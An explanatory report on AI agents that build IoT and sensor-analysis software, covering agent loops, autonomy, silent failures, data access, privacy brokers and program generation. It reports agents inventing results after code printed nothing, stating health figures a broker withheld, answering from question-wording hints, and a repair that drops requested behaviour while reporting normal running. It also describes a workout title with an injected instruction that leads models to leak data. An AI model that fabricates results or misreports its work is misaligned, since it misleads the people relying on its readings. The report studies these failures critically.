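# Fully automated AI agents for IoT and sensor-data software: reliability, human oversight and where end-to-end automation breaks down

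## What it means for an AI agent to build sensor software on its own

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that measure their surroundings and send the measurements over a network. Examples include fitness watches, smart thermostats, electricity meters and vibration sensors bolted to factory pumps. Many also contain *actuators*, parts such as locks, heaters and valves that change the physical world.

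The raw measurements mean little to the device's owner until a program turns them into an answer, such as a heart rate or a warning that the pump's bearing is wearing out. Until recently, an engineer wrote this *sensor program* by hand and rewrote it whenever the sensors or the question changed. A *build agent* takes over that job. It is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools that let it write, run and revise code in a loop until it decides the task is done. The automation is *end-to-end* when the agent goes from a written request to a running program without a human reviewing any step.

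### From readings to an answer

Suppose a person wears a chest patch that records an *electrocardiogram* (ECG), a trace of the small voltage the heart produces as it beats, and asks a build agent for a program that finds every heartbeat in the recording. *AutoIOT* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a GPT-4 agent nearly the same task, using a public collection of ECG recordings instead of the wearer's own. Each beat leaves a tall, narrow spike in the trace, called the *R-peak*, so the program can find heartbeats by finding R-peaks.

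The patch *samples* the voltage, storing one number at regular intervals. At 200 readings a second, a day produces just over 17 million numbers. The file may contain nothing else, in which case the program has to get the interval between readings from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's documentation.

The program next cleans the signal. Breathing makes the signal drift slowly up and down, muscles and mains electricity add a fast jitter, and a loose electrode leaves gaps with no usable signal. A band-pass filter removes changes that are too slow or too fast to belong to an R-peak. There is no standard fix for the gaps. The program can skip them, fill them with estimates or flag them, and the choice affects the result. It then cuts the cleaned signal into *windows*, short stretches that often last a few seconds, and treats each one as an example. A ten-second window of this recording holds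 2,000 readings and, at a resting pulse of 60 beats a minute, about ten heartbeats.

A simple rule can be enough to analyse the ECG. The program counts a peak wherever the filtered signal rises above a threshold, and it adjusts the threshold to the signal's recent strength because the peaks shrink when the patch shifts. This gives a list of beat times, from which the program calculates the heart rate. Rules are harder to write for telling walking from climbing stairs with a motion sensor. For that task, the program usually computes *features*, which are summary numbers such as the average or the dominant frequency of each window, and passes them to a model trained on labelled examples. A neural network can also take the window directly. The result may go to a dashboard or trigger an action, such as a message to a relative.

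Data from other sensors goes through much the same stages. *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (Dehury, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. It collects air-quality, temperature, humidity, wind and soil readings, screens them for noise, normalises them, analyses them and publishes the results. In all these cases, a one-sentence request settles very few of the choices involved. The owner of the chest patch did not mention filter limits, thresholds or what should happen when the patch comes loose, so the build agent decides all of these.

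### The loop of a build agent

A language model only produces text. The ordinary code around it, the *harness*, runs its tool calls and can block, check or log them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the two work together in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run on the computer. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again.

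For the heartbeat request, the loop might go like this. The agent opens the recording to see how the file is laid out and drafts a plan. It writes a first version of the program and runs it, but Python stops with an error because a package is missing. The agent installs the package and tries again. The program now outputs 31 beats a minute, which the agent judges too low for a living adult, so it lowers the threshold. The next run gives 75 beats a minute, and the agent tells the owner that the program works.

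That last message also ends the loop. As soon as the model replies without a tool call, control returns to the user, whatever state the program is in. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a comparable agent, describes optional caps on the number of turns and on the money spent, neither of which applies by default. Such caps help when an agent runs for too long, but they don't prevent it from stopping too early.

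The harness can also intercept a tool call before it runs and change or block it, using code that Anthropic's documentation calls *hooks*. If a hook blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach. This control matters more in sensor systems than in office software because some of the tool calls have physical effects, as *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) points out.

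A harness can also enforce an *intervention point*, a fixed place where the agent must stop until a person decides or confirms something. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one, which writes and runs long-lived programs for homes, labs and factories. When generated code needs a software package that is not on an approved list, the system waits for the operator to agree before installing it. A running program can also ask its operator a question and wait for the reply. This is useful, but it counts as an intervention point only if the model that wrote the program could not leave the question out.

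### How much the agent does alone

Engineers graded automation by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer.

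Three degrees of autonomy are enough to describe agents that build sensor software. In the first, the agent only suggests code, and a person reads it, copies it and decides whether to run it. In the second, the agent writes and runs the code itself but stops to ask for approval, which makes the user what Feng and colleagues call an approver. In the third, the agent acts alone, and the user is an observer who can read the logs and switch the agent off.

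An agent that acts after approval can have a little autonomy or a lot, depending on what the person approves. In the demonstration of Wactorz, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, the user asks in a chat window for a lamp to come on whenever the laptop's camera detects a person. The user approves only the plan that the system proposes. The system then writes the code, starts it, and repairs it after errors without anyone reading it.

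Dehury and colleagues aim from the outset for devices that upgrade their own programs "with minimal to no human involvement". Research systems therefore already reach the highest degree of autonomy, at least in the sense that nobody has to look at the code. Whether they are reliable enough to justify that autonomy is a separate question, and the vocabulary can blur the two. *Data Agents* (2026), which grades data-analysis agents from L0 to L5, defines an L4 agent as one so autonomous and reliable that it needs no human supervision. In practice, an owner can easily switch off the supervision of an unreliable agent, so an agent that runs unsupervised is not necessarily reliable.

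Android Authority's *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup* is a first-hand account of connecting Claude, in June 2026, to Home Assistant, popular software for running a smart home. Claude read the state of the owner's lights, air conditioning and air-quality sensors, and at his request wrote a routine to control his study lamps and a bookshelf light with a single button. On the first test, the bookshelf light stayed on when it should have gone off. He had Claude read the log, which showed that the routine had misread the state of a lamp and taken the wrong branch, and they fixed it. He followed each step, ready to cut the connection, and he advises readers against giving Claude unsupervised access. SmartHomeScene's *Home Assistant MCP Server*, a guide to setting up a similar connection, is less cautious and tells owners to click "Always allow".

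Default settings are also moving toward less human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on its Pro, Max and Team plans have run without a person approving each action since August 14, unless the user chose otherwise. On October 22 Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. An automated check instead blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Because it looks for dangerous commands, it can miss a program that calculates the wrong heart rate.

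### Silent failures

A *silent failure* is a wrong or missing result for which no error signal reaches a person who can act on it. A failure is still silent if the only warning is in a log file that nobody opens. A crash, by contrast, stops the program and usually leaves an error message.

The heartbeat program may already contain a hidden error. Suppose the patch takes 200 readings a second, but the agent found no rate in the file and assumed 250. The wearer's heart beats 60 times a minute, so the R-peaks are one second, or 200 readings, apart. The program divides 200 by 250, gets 0.8 seconds between beats, and reports a pulse of 75. The program doesn't crash, and 75 is an ordinary pulse. The result can also go missing. If the patch slips at night and the program skips the stretches without a signal, no alarm goes off, and the wearer assumes that nothing is wrong.

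A build agent handles crashes far better than plausible wrong numbers, because a crash produces an error message that the model can work on and a wrong number does not. The check that Dehury and colleagues run before installation has the same weakness. It runs the new code on sample readings and is meant to catch unmet requirements as well as runtime errors, but the published algorithm sends code back for correction only when the run fails, so the program with the wrong sampling rate would pass.

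Repairing a crash can produce a silent failure. In the Wactorz demonstration, the user asks for a second program that counts the people seen by the camera and, on reaching ten, divides the count by zero, a deliberate fault. The division fails three times in four seconds. The system sends the code and error message to the model, installs the repaired version and reports that the program has recovered and is running normally. The count continues from ten without a reset, but the division the user asked for is gone. "A repair restores liveness, not intent," Kasnesis and colleagues write, and they leave the operator to judge whether the new code still does what was requested. This single run with a planted fault shows how a repair can remove requested behaviour, but not how often this happens. In the heartbeat program, deleting a failing check for a loose electrode would also keep the program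 running, but without the check.

All software can fail silently, but the problem is worse in sensor software, partly because hardly anyone can judge the readings by eye. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT*, note that IoT data are often impossible for people to interpret, which is also why good labels are scarce. ECG is one of the easier cases, since a cardiologist can read a trace, though not 17 million numbers a day. Nobody reads raw radar or Wi-Fi measurements by eye.

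The agent also has only the recorded file and no access to the heart, so it cannot check its program's output directly. To score the program, it needs *ground truth*, meaning independently known correct answers. The public database that Shen and colleagues used provides these as marked heartbeats, but the wearer's own recording has no such marks. A good score on the database does not guarantee that the program will work for the wearer because, as Wei and colleagues observe, models that work in one setting often fail in another. Some faults cannot be found even with access to a device. *LoopHIL* (2026) describes an agent that sets up radio links between small devices, where some incompatibilities are undetectable from any single device, so the agent works with a bench of real hardware and measuring instruments.

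Finally, the owner often cannot read the code. In the forum thread *Using Claude Code to manage your Home Assistant config is pretty amazing*, one participant who is "not a coder" reports building many automations, scripts and sensors that would otherwise have been out of reach. That is a real gain, but these users cannot check the code when something seems off. This may not matter much with a lamp, since anyone can see that it is still on, but nothing visible shows that a pulse reading of 75 should have been 60.

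### The steps of the work

Between the request and a program in daily use, an error can enter or slip through at each of these steps:

1. The agent gets at the readings, either by sending data to the model or by sending code to the place where the data are.
2. It turns the request into a working program.
3. It tests the program and reports an accuracy, which may or may not be real.
4. Someone or something looks for the errors that leave a normal-looking result.
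5. The program moves onto the device, with its limited memory and power.
6. It runs for months, while sensors age, batteries fade and the wearer's habits change.

A person could step in at any of these points. Checking takes time, so it matters where a check is worthwhile and whether the reviewer would notice that 75 should have been 60.

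## What sensor data the agent can reach, and what it does when it cannot

A build agent needs access to the recording to look for heartbeats in it. The harness can paste the readings into the model's *prompt*, the text that the model receives with each request. It can also leave the readings where they are and run model-written code there. A more restrictive design gives the agent access only through a *data broker*, software that computes answers from the stored readings and releases only what a permission allows. The choice affects which analyses are possible and how much of the wearer's record reaches the company that runs the model.

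### How much fits in a prompt

The public ECG recordings that Shen and colleagues used have 360 readings a second on each channel, or about 31 million a day. Language models process text in *tokens*, fragments of a few characters, and a reading with the comma after it takes about two. A day of data from one channel would fill about 62 million tokens. A model that accepts a million tokens at once could take in about 23 minutes of it, with no room left for the request.

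Shrinking a sensor record to fit in a prompt removes detail. Shen and colleagues note that earlier systems lowered the resolution of their readings to do this, and that accuracy suffered. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for summaries. Daily or weekly figures keep long-term trends steady when some readings are missing, but they smooth out short events, such as an episode of irregular heartbeat, that minute-level data can still capture. An R-peak in an ECG lasts about a tenth of a second, so even a one-second average would blur it.

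Many questions need far less detail than that. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put up to 500 days of a person's record directly into the prompt, using one value a day for each of 16 measures, such as resting heart rate and sleep duration. That comes to 8,000 numbers at most. Other records become too long for the prompt within weeks. When *BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) extended the history in a stress-detection task from 7 to 28 days, the text exceeded the model's limit.

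### What code access adds

File size matters much less when the agent uses code, because the program processes the readings and the model receives only what the program prints. Google's Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), described in *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024), works this way. It receives each wearer's record as two tables, one of daily statistics and one of workouts. The model analyses them with short Python programs, in the same kind of loop as a build agent, and can also search the web.

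The team generated 4,000 factual questions from templates, such as how many days in the last seven the wearer took more than 5,000 steps. PHIA answered over 84% of them correctly. The four wearers were synthetic, created by a generator that the team built from the records of 30,000 real wearers. The tables held daily summaries, which are much easier to analyse than a raw signal.

That score measures the whole agent, so it does not show how much the code contributed. Two studies from 2026 compare the same model on the same questions with and without code. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) used two multiple-choice tests, TimeSeriesExam and TSFU, on properties such as trends and anomalies. Lee and colleagues wrote 4,084 questions, each with ten possible answers, about the records of 200 real wearers.

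| Test | Model | Readings in the prompt | Code only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam | gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% | 40.1% |
| TimeSeriesExam | Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% | 40.1% |
| TSFU | gpt-oss-120b | 55.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 29.3% |
| WearableQA | GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | not tested | 71.3% | 10% |

Using code as well as the readings improved results in every row. Code alone was less reliable. Qwen3-Next-80B did worse with it than with the plain numbers, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to its weak coding. Their series are general test signals, so the result applies only loosely to sensor data. When gpt-oss-120b read the numbers directly on TimeSeriesExam, it used 3.3 times as many tokens as with code alone and ran out of its allowance on 26.8% of the questions.

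GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 45.0% to 72.9% on questions that require a calculation over the record, but only from 63.5% to 68.1% on questions that require medical interpretation. When Lee and colleagues presented the same readings in different text layouts, the overall score changed by about a point. Replacing the numbers with charts lowered it to 36.6% or less.

A day-long ECG recording does not fit in a build agent's prompt, but the agent can look at a short stretch of the signal and use code to process the rest. This is a reasonable compromise if the short stretch resembles the rest of the recording.

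Code access can also make matters worse. Wu and colleagues compared a PHIA-style agent with a plain prompt on the task of predicting how wearers had rated their own mood, stress or anxiety. They measured the average distance between prediction and rating, so lower is better. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, the results depended on the data:

- For stress, predicted from Fitbit records, the code agent's error was 0.54, against 0.64 for the prompt.
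- For anxiety, predicted from a mix of phone and Fitbit data, it was 1.41 against 0.83.
- For mood, predicted from raw phone signals, it was 1.11 against 0.42.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results on phone data to code that didn't match the table's layout. The table had about 18 half-hour rows for each day. An agent running on Qwen2.5-14B averaged or summed the rows without first combining them into days, so the code ran but the agent misinterpreted the result. Using fewer signals sometimes reduced the error. On the anxiety task, the same agent's error fell from 1.52 to 1.05 when the researchers removed the phone data and kept only the Fitbit measures.

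The predictions were still not good. A baseline that always guessed the average rating had an error of 0.48 on stress and 0.80 on anxiety, lower than either method with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the comparison above. Code makes calculations over a record more reliable, but it cannot make the predictions accurate if the readings are only weakly related to the wearer's mood.

### What leaves the device when the code runs locally

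Running the code locally should also protect privacy, since nobody has to upload the sensor readings. Shen and colleagues make this argument for AutoIOT, their system for writing sensor-analysis programs, and state that it sends only the user's requirements to the cloud model.

AutoIOT's own description of its repair loop contradicts this. The harness runs each version of the program on the user's data and sends the output and any error logs to GPT-4, so that the model can fix bugs and improve accuracy. In the heartbeat task, the output may be only an accuracy figure for each recording, but if the agent adds a print statement to track down a bug, the output could include part of the ECG itself. Error messages can also contain data. When Python fails to convert a table cell into a number, the message typically quotes the cell's contents. AutoIOT keeps file paths out of its prompts by having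 the user enter them when the program runs, but a "file not found" error prints the path.

Merrill and colleagues are more careful about PHIA, writing that code "can help reduce the risk" of leaking raw data because the model sees only the outcome of the analysis, which is generally an aggregate or a trend. However, Wu and colleagues published a sample run of a PHIA-style agent in which the agent starts by printing the first rows of the table, including dates and measurements, and the harness passes them to the model. Analysts usually begin by looking at a few rows, but the model's own code determines how many it prints.

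AutoIOT reduces network traffic. In the heartbeat task, it used 8 MB, mostly for prompts, while a system that sent the readings themselves to the model used more than 50 MB. But traffic is a poor measure of privacy, because a line of output revealing that the wearer has an irregular heartbeat takes up less than 100 bytes.

The privacy claim is sounder for the finished program, which can run on the device for months without contacting a model. Sensor data is exposed mainly while the agent is building or repairing the program. An owner could have the agent build the program on public recordings and run only the final version on private ones, but the agent would then not see errors that occur only with the owner's data.

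Shen and colleagues suggest running the language model locally as well, which would keep the repair loop on the owner's hardware. The two models they ran in their lab, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, were less accurate than GPT-4 at the heartbeat task. Both have long been superseded, so this result is weak evidence about current local models. A harness could also cap or filter the output before it goes to a cloud model, though this would make some bugs harder to find.

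### A broker between the agent and the record

With a data broker, neither the model nor its code touches the readings. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, describe one for data from watches and other wearables. Suppose that on 25 November a wearer asks an AI assistant how many steps they took in the seven days up to yesterday. The request goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the question to the broker in plain language.
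2. A *planner*, which is a separate language model (Llama 3.3 70B), turns the question into a typed query: the metric is steps, the operation is a total, and the period is 18 to 24 November. The planner sees the question, the date and a catalogue of 15 metrics and eight operations, but never the stored record. If nothing in the catalogue fits, it refuses.
3. A *policy gate*, made of ordinary code, compares the query with the permission that the wearer has given this assistant for one purpose, such as sleep coaching. It rejects metrics that the permission does not cover and shortens periods that reach too far back.
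4. The gate then chooses how much detail to release. The four levels are a yes-or-no flag, a rough category such as "below usual", values with units, and raw samples. It picks the least detailed level that can answer the query, or a coarser one if the permission stops there.
5. Tested code computes the total from the record. The assistant receives a short packet with the result and any warnings about the data.
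6. The broker writes a receipt for every release and every refusal. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a later change to the log is detectable, although not if the broker's operator makes it.

Kodathala and colleagues compared the broker with raw context, where the model had the full 45-day export in its prompt, and open tools, where the model could fetch any metric for any dates. Nine models answered 100 questions about ten synthetic people. Most of these people's records contained a planted complication, such as a duplicate source, a time-zone change or a gap.

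Pooled across models, accuracy was 97% with the broker, 83% with raw context and 82% with open tools. The broker's gain over raw context was 14 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 18). The gain shrinks to about 7 points if the comparison excludes both the raw-context runs that hit their output limit and a trend question whose answer key matches the broker's own rule.

Weaker models improved the most. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% to 98%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 already scored 96% and 98% with raw context, and the study could not detect an improvement for either. The results also don't show which part of the broker helped, because the weaker models received both computed values and warnings about the data, and some were also helped by a planner larger than themselves.

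In the privacy test, each assistant had a limited role and received a request that could lead it to exceed that role. In one scenario, a scheduling assistant drafts a message to the wearer's manager about moving a meeting and cites the wearer's sleep data as the reason. In another, the title of a stored workout contains an instruction to add the wearer's weight to a summary for a coach. The models disclosed something they should not have in 55.0% of runs with raw context, 23.7% with open tools, and 1 of 300 with the broker.

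This difference is largely built into the design. In every scenario the permission withheld the figures that counted as a leak, so the model could leak one only by making it up, as happened in the single case. The test confirms that the gate enforces its rules, but it does not show that models become less likely to reveal figures they can access. The three frontier models also needed little help, since each leaked in at most 1 of 20 runs under any of the designs.

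With the broker, the model provider still receives much less health data, a median of 934 characters per question compared with 11,630 with raw context. Open tools sent even less, a median of 666 characters, because the models usually fetched one metric for a short period. However, open tools don't prevent a model from fetching the rest of the data.

The restrictions reduced accuracy. On the PHIA questions that the broker's operations could answer, the broker scored 50%, compared with 56% for raw context. The strongest models lost the most, with GPT-6.2 Astra falling from 65% to 45%. In many of the failures, the wearer asked on how many days something had happened, and the gate released only a yes or no. After two rounds of changes, the broker matched raw context on fresh questions, with both scoring 55% across six open-weight models. It still trailed, at 40% to 47%, when scored against PHIA's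 own answer key, which has faults such as counting "the last seven days" as eight. More than half of PHIA's 4,000 questions need operations that the broker does not offer.

Kodathala and colleagues tested their own system with questions and scoring rules they had written, and they acknowledge that some of the rules favour it. As a check, they included the PHIA questions and real Fitbit data. On the Fitbit data, the original broker helped four of the six models but hurt the two that had done best without it. The revised version removed most of that loss. They did not compare the broker with an agent that writes its own code, so the study does not show which gives better answers.

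The broker would be of little use for the heartbeat program. AskWearables lists ECG among its sensitive categories only so that the gate can refuse it by name, and none of its eight operations detects peaks in a signal. A broker suits questions about a record that someone has already summarised, but an agent developing a new analysis needs the signal itself or a realistic substitute.

### Permissions, vendor terms and law

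The phone or the vendor often decides what data the agent can reach. On an iPhone, an app must ask the user for each type of health data separately. According to Apple's documentation for HealthKit, the phone's store of health records, an app cannot find out whether the user has refused it permission to read. It gets no data of that type, as if none existed. This protects the user, since even a refusal can reveal something, but a program can then report zero steps for a person who walked all day. Health Connect, the Android equivalent, by default limits an app to data from the 30 days before the user first gave it permission, and older data needs a separate permission. Without that permission, a program that calculates a yearly average would be averaging a much shorter period.

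Vendors also set conditions on how their data is used. In November 2024 Strava, a service for recording runs and rides, changed its API terms to forbid other companies from using its data in AI models. A build agent with a working password can easily miss such a rule, because the download still works. The gate in AskWearables does not give any AI agent data from such vendors, even if the wearer has given permission.

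Two European Union laws have opposing effects. One, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts what organisations may do with personal data. They must limit the data to what their purpose requires, and they may process health data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent. The regulation does not apply to individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, such as analysing their own ECG at home, but it does apply to the company that provides the cloud model.

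The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, entitles users of connected products to the data they generate, free of charge and, where technically feasible, continuously and in real time. Products put on the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible by design, where relevant and technically feasible. The right covers raw and lightly processed readings but not conclusions the manufacturer derives from them, so a user may be able to get a heart-rate series but not the manufacturer's proprietary recovery score. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so anyone relying on a particular provision should check its current wording.

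The United States has no single equivalent. Its best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), limits what healthcare organisations and their contractors may disclose to what the purpose requires. Kodathala and colleagues point out that most data from consumer wearables falls outside HIPAA, though other rules cover part of the gap. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule, an unauthorised disclosure by a health app counts as a breach, and Washington State's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect or share such data. A harness that sends a customer's readings to a cloud model while repairing a program could therefore cause a legal problem even without an attacker.

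### When the readings do not arrive

An agent that cannot get the data it needs should stop and report the problem. Whether it does so depends on the model and on how clearly the harness signals the failure. In the AskWearables study, the correct answer to five of the 100 questions was "unknown", because days of data were missing or the watch had not synced. The three frontier models gave this answer every time, with or without the broker. Llama 3.3 70B never gave it with raw context, but did in three of the five cases with the broker.

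In one of the two cases it missed, the packet included a warning that the step total covered only four of seven days and that the true total was unknown, but the model still answered with the partial total, 29,680 steps. Kodathala and colleagues found this to be the most common kind of error with the broker. On real Fitbit data, six open-weight models answered "unknown" in only 3 of the 48 runs where it was the sole correct answer, compared with 12 with raw context. A warning in the text is evidently not enough to stop a weaker model from reporting a number it has been given.

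Working from only part of the data can sharply reduce even a strong model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues removed the longer history from the records and left only the period in question. On questions that depended on the history, such as whether a reading was unusual for that person, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 75.9% to 39.8%. The model had to choose one of ten answers, so the test shows how much the missing data mattered but not whether the model would have reported that data was missing. A build agent runs a similar risk when it prints the first five rows of a file and designs the program around them. Those rows show the column names but would not reveal, for example, that the sensor stopped recording at three in the morning.

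The worst response is to invent the missing result. Wu and colleagues saw this in a run of their PHIA-style agent on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. The agent had to estimate a person's stress on a given day. It wrote code to compare that day with the week before, but the code broke off before printing anything, and the harness returned only the message "Code executed (no output)". The agent tried three more times with the same outcome, and the harness then required a final answer. Without having computed any of it, the model wrote that steps and active minutes had dropped significantly and that sleep efficiency was notably lower than usual, and it gave a stress score of 4.

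Eight of the ten runs traced on this dataset ended with such a made-up justification. The 82 traced runs on the anxiety dataset produced 168 empty outputs, about two per run. The problem was hard to see from the average error. The agent predicted a stress level of 3 on 77.4% of the days, whatever the readings were. Because 3 is close to the average rating, its error was 0.57, not much worse than the baseline's 0.48.

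Ten runs with a small, older model cannot establish how often current agents invent data. The researchers saw the same patterns in other small models, and they attribute them more to the connection between the model and the code runner than to the model's reasoning. The connection is partly at fault, since the harness treated code without output as a success and then required an answer. It could return an error whenever a program prints nothing, and accept "could not be computed" as a final answer.

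Explicit refusals seem to lead to less invented data. In the privacy test of AskWearables, the gate refused 172 requests for data across 74 runs. The only invented figure recorded came from gpt-oss-20b, which told the manager that the wearer had slept "about 5 hours" when the broker had released only a rough category. Two later versions of the broker each produced one run in which the model stated a resting heart rate after the broker had denied the whole request. These counts are low, but the automatic detector checked only for particular figures, such as weight and heart rate, so it could have missed other inventions.

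Some agents answer without using the data even when they can access it. Rechtorík and colleagues used a second language model to classify how their agents reached each answer. Agents that could access the series only through code based about 6% of their answers on something other than the data, most often supposed hints in the wording of the question. Of the answers they gave without code, 42.0% were correct.

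These agents were all answering single questions, but a build agent could write the substitution into the program itself, for example as a few lines that generate sample heartbeats whenever the real file fails to open. The program would then pass a test run without the recording and keep producing a plausible pulse after the patch had lost its connection. An easy way to catch this is to remove the recording and run the program again. If it still reports a heart rate, the number does not come from the wearer.

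## How the agent turns a request into a working program

When Shen and colleagues asked a language model for a program that detects heartbeats in a raw ECG, it returned empty functions or code that relied on nonexistent packages. They got a working program by guiding the model by hand. They gave it papers on heartbeat detection, asked for an outline, had it code each step separately, joined the pieces, fixed the bugs and sent the results back for it to improve. This took expertise and several rounds. AutoIOT, their 2025 agent, automates the same steps with GPT-4.

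### From request to program in AutoIOT

A request to AutoIOT has four parts: the goal, any remarks, the program's input and its output. The goal in the heartbeat task was to load every recording in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, detect all the R-peaks and report the accuracy for each recording. The agent then works through seven steps:

1. **Background search.** The model lists the terms it needs to look up, here the name of the database, "ECG data" and "R-peaks". A search tool fetches web pages about them, and the harness stores the pages in a database. Later prompts include the passages closest in meaning to the request.
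2. **Outline.** The model drafts the main steps of the algorithm.
3. **Detailed design.** It chooses a technique for each step, searching the web again as needed.
4. **One function per subtask.** It writes each function separately, with a fixed name, inputs and outputs. The prompt forbids empty functions and tells the model to check that the packages exist.
5. **Integration.** It joins the functions, makes their variable names consistent and adds a main function, so that a single command starts the program. It also writes a short manual.
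6. **Repair.** The harness runs the program on the user's data in a sandbox and returns any error messages to the model until the program runs.
7. **Improvement.** The harness sends back the program's output and asks for more advanced algorithms, which restarts the work from the outline. After five rounds, the model picks the version with the best result.

The heartbeat task took 25 minutes. In one published example, the first version of the program crashed, the second fixed the bug, and later versions used more advanced methods and scored higher.

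In the improvement rounds, the agent uses the heartbeats marked in the database to check whether each new version is more accurate than earlier ones. The chest patch's recording had no marked heartbeats, so the agent could not tell whether a more advanced version worked better.

### How the programs compared with hand-written ones

Shen and colleagues tested AutoIOT on four tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. In heartbeat detection, its programs were more accurate than two of the five published algorithms in the comparison, Pan-Tompkins and Engzee. They also located the peaks more precisely than Pan-Tompkins and a third algorithm, Christov. Matching such algorithms without human help is an achievement, but Engzee dates from 1979 and Pan-Tompkins from 1985. Some of the accuracy may also come from looser scoring, since one program raised its score by counting detections further from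 the true beat as correct.

The second task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors. AutoIOT's programs beat two simple neural networks from GitHub but lost to three more elaborate ones. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses to the trial and error needed to choose a network's settings, such as its size and learning rate. When a user suggested a range of settings, the model could write code to search through them.

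The third task used millimetre-wave radar to recognise activities, with a dataset too new to be in GPT-4's training data. The fourth combined audio, depth images and radar. All of AutoIOT's programs for the fourth task had the same basic design as the hand-written baseline, with one network for each signal and a classifier that combines them. A request that mentioned limited memory produced a smaller, faster and less accurate program, and a request for high accuracy produced a larger and slower one.

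The team switched off each step in turn on the heartbeat and radar tasks to find out which ones mattered. They measured how often a program ran on the first attempt and how many improvement rounds it took to reach 80% accuracy.

- Without the background search, heartbeat programs ran almost as often as before. Far fewer radar programs ran, and they never reached 80%, because GPT-4 did not know the layout of the new dataset and chose the network's settings at random.
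- Dropping either the outline or the detailed design did little harm. When the team dropped both, the model went back to writing empty functions.
- Without feedback from running the code, about as many programs ran at the first attempt, but they needed many more rounds to become accurate.

More rounds brought smaller and smaller gains after about the fifth, while the time needed rose sharply.

The heartbeat task is therefore an easy case. Much of the required knowledge was already built into GPT-4, and textbooks and code libraries cover the rest. The radar result better indicates how the agent performs with an unfamiliar sensor, where it depends on finding the right documentation.

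### Choosing a suitable method

An agent can look up the right background and still choose a poor method. The Python library SciPy has a function, find_peaks, that finds every point higher than its neighbours. It is an obvious choice for finding R-peaks, but it was not designed for ECGs and typically fails on the irregular ECGs of heart patients. *GPIoT* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 28 of 100 heartbeat programs written by MapCoder, a general coding agent that looks up background knowledge, used methods suited to the task.

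They then compared eight systems on the same ECG database. Three open coding models relied on find_peaks, and their programs found over 80% of the real heartbeats but also reported many false ones. MapCoder, running on GPT-4o, used more advanced methods this time, including filtering and adaptive thresholds, but its programs did worse than the others. The researchers suspect that so many processing stages distorted a fairly simple signal.

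Their own system, GPIoT, is meant to build the missing knowledge into the model. They trained versions of Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on about 36,000 examples of splitting an IoT problem into subtasks and 35,000 examples of writing the code. GPIoT runs on a single graphics card, so the request can stay on the owner's hardware. On average, its heartbeat detection programs had 64.7% higher precision (the share of reported beats that are real) and 16.9% higher recall (the share of real beats found) than those from the seven rivals, which included GPT-4o.

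Early versions also often went wrong in the handoff from planning to coding. With one model trained to plan and another to code, only 53.4% of the programs ran. In another early test, the coding model received the plan as plain text instead of a structured specification, and only 23.6% ran. The final system trains the two models partly together and uses a third to rewrite the plan in a fixed format.

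Shen and colleagues also created IoTBench, a set of 100 IoT planning and coding tasks with hand-made test cases. Nearly all the other systems tested against GPIoT solved a much smaller share of the coding tasks than CodeLlama, an older open model, solves on a standard test of general programming. GPIoT did best, but it had the advantage of training on examples from the same collection as the benchmark tasks, although the team kept the test tasks out of training.

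*You Don't Need To Train* (Yuan and Bian, 2026) describes *agentic heuristic learning*, a different approach to choosing a method. The agent writes explicit rules for recognising activities, tries them on examples and repairs the ones that fail, without training a neural network. The finished program needs no language model and consists of rules that a person can read and edit. The paper reports strong results on eleven datasets. Because the rules are readable, a person who reviews them can more easily spot an unsuitable method.

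### What a short request leaves open

The AutoIOT request named the dataset, the feature to detect and the score to report, but the owner of the chest patch named none of these. Such gaps matter more in new software, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build whole projects. A missing detail usually affects one function or one fix in an existing program, but in a program built from nothing it can affect the structure, the packages the program depends on, how it is tested and what it does in unusual cases.

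One extra sentence in the request can change the program considerably. GPIoT received several versions of a request for a program that recognises activities from Wi-Fi signals on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running AI models. When told to ignore memory limits, it built a large model with nearly 100% accuracy. When told to stay under 50 MB, it built one that needed about 50 MB and was about 5% less accurate. Both programs do what the user asked, but a user who doesn't mention memory may get one that doesn't fit on the device.

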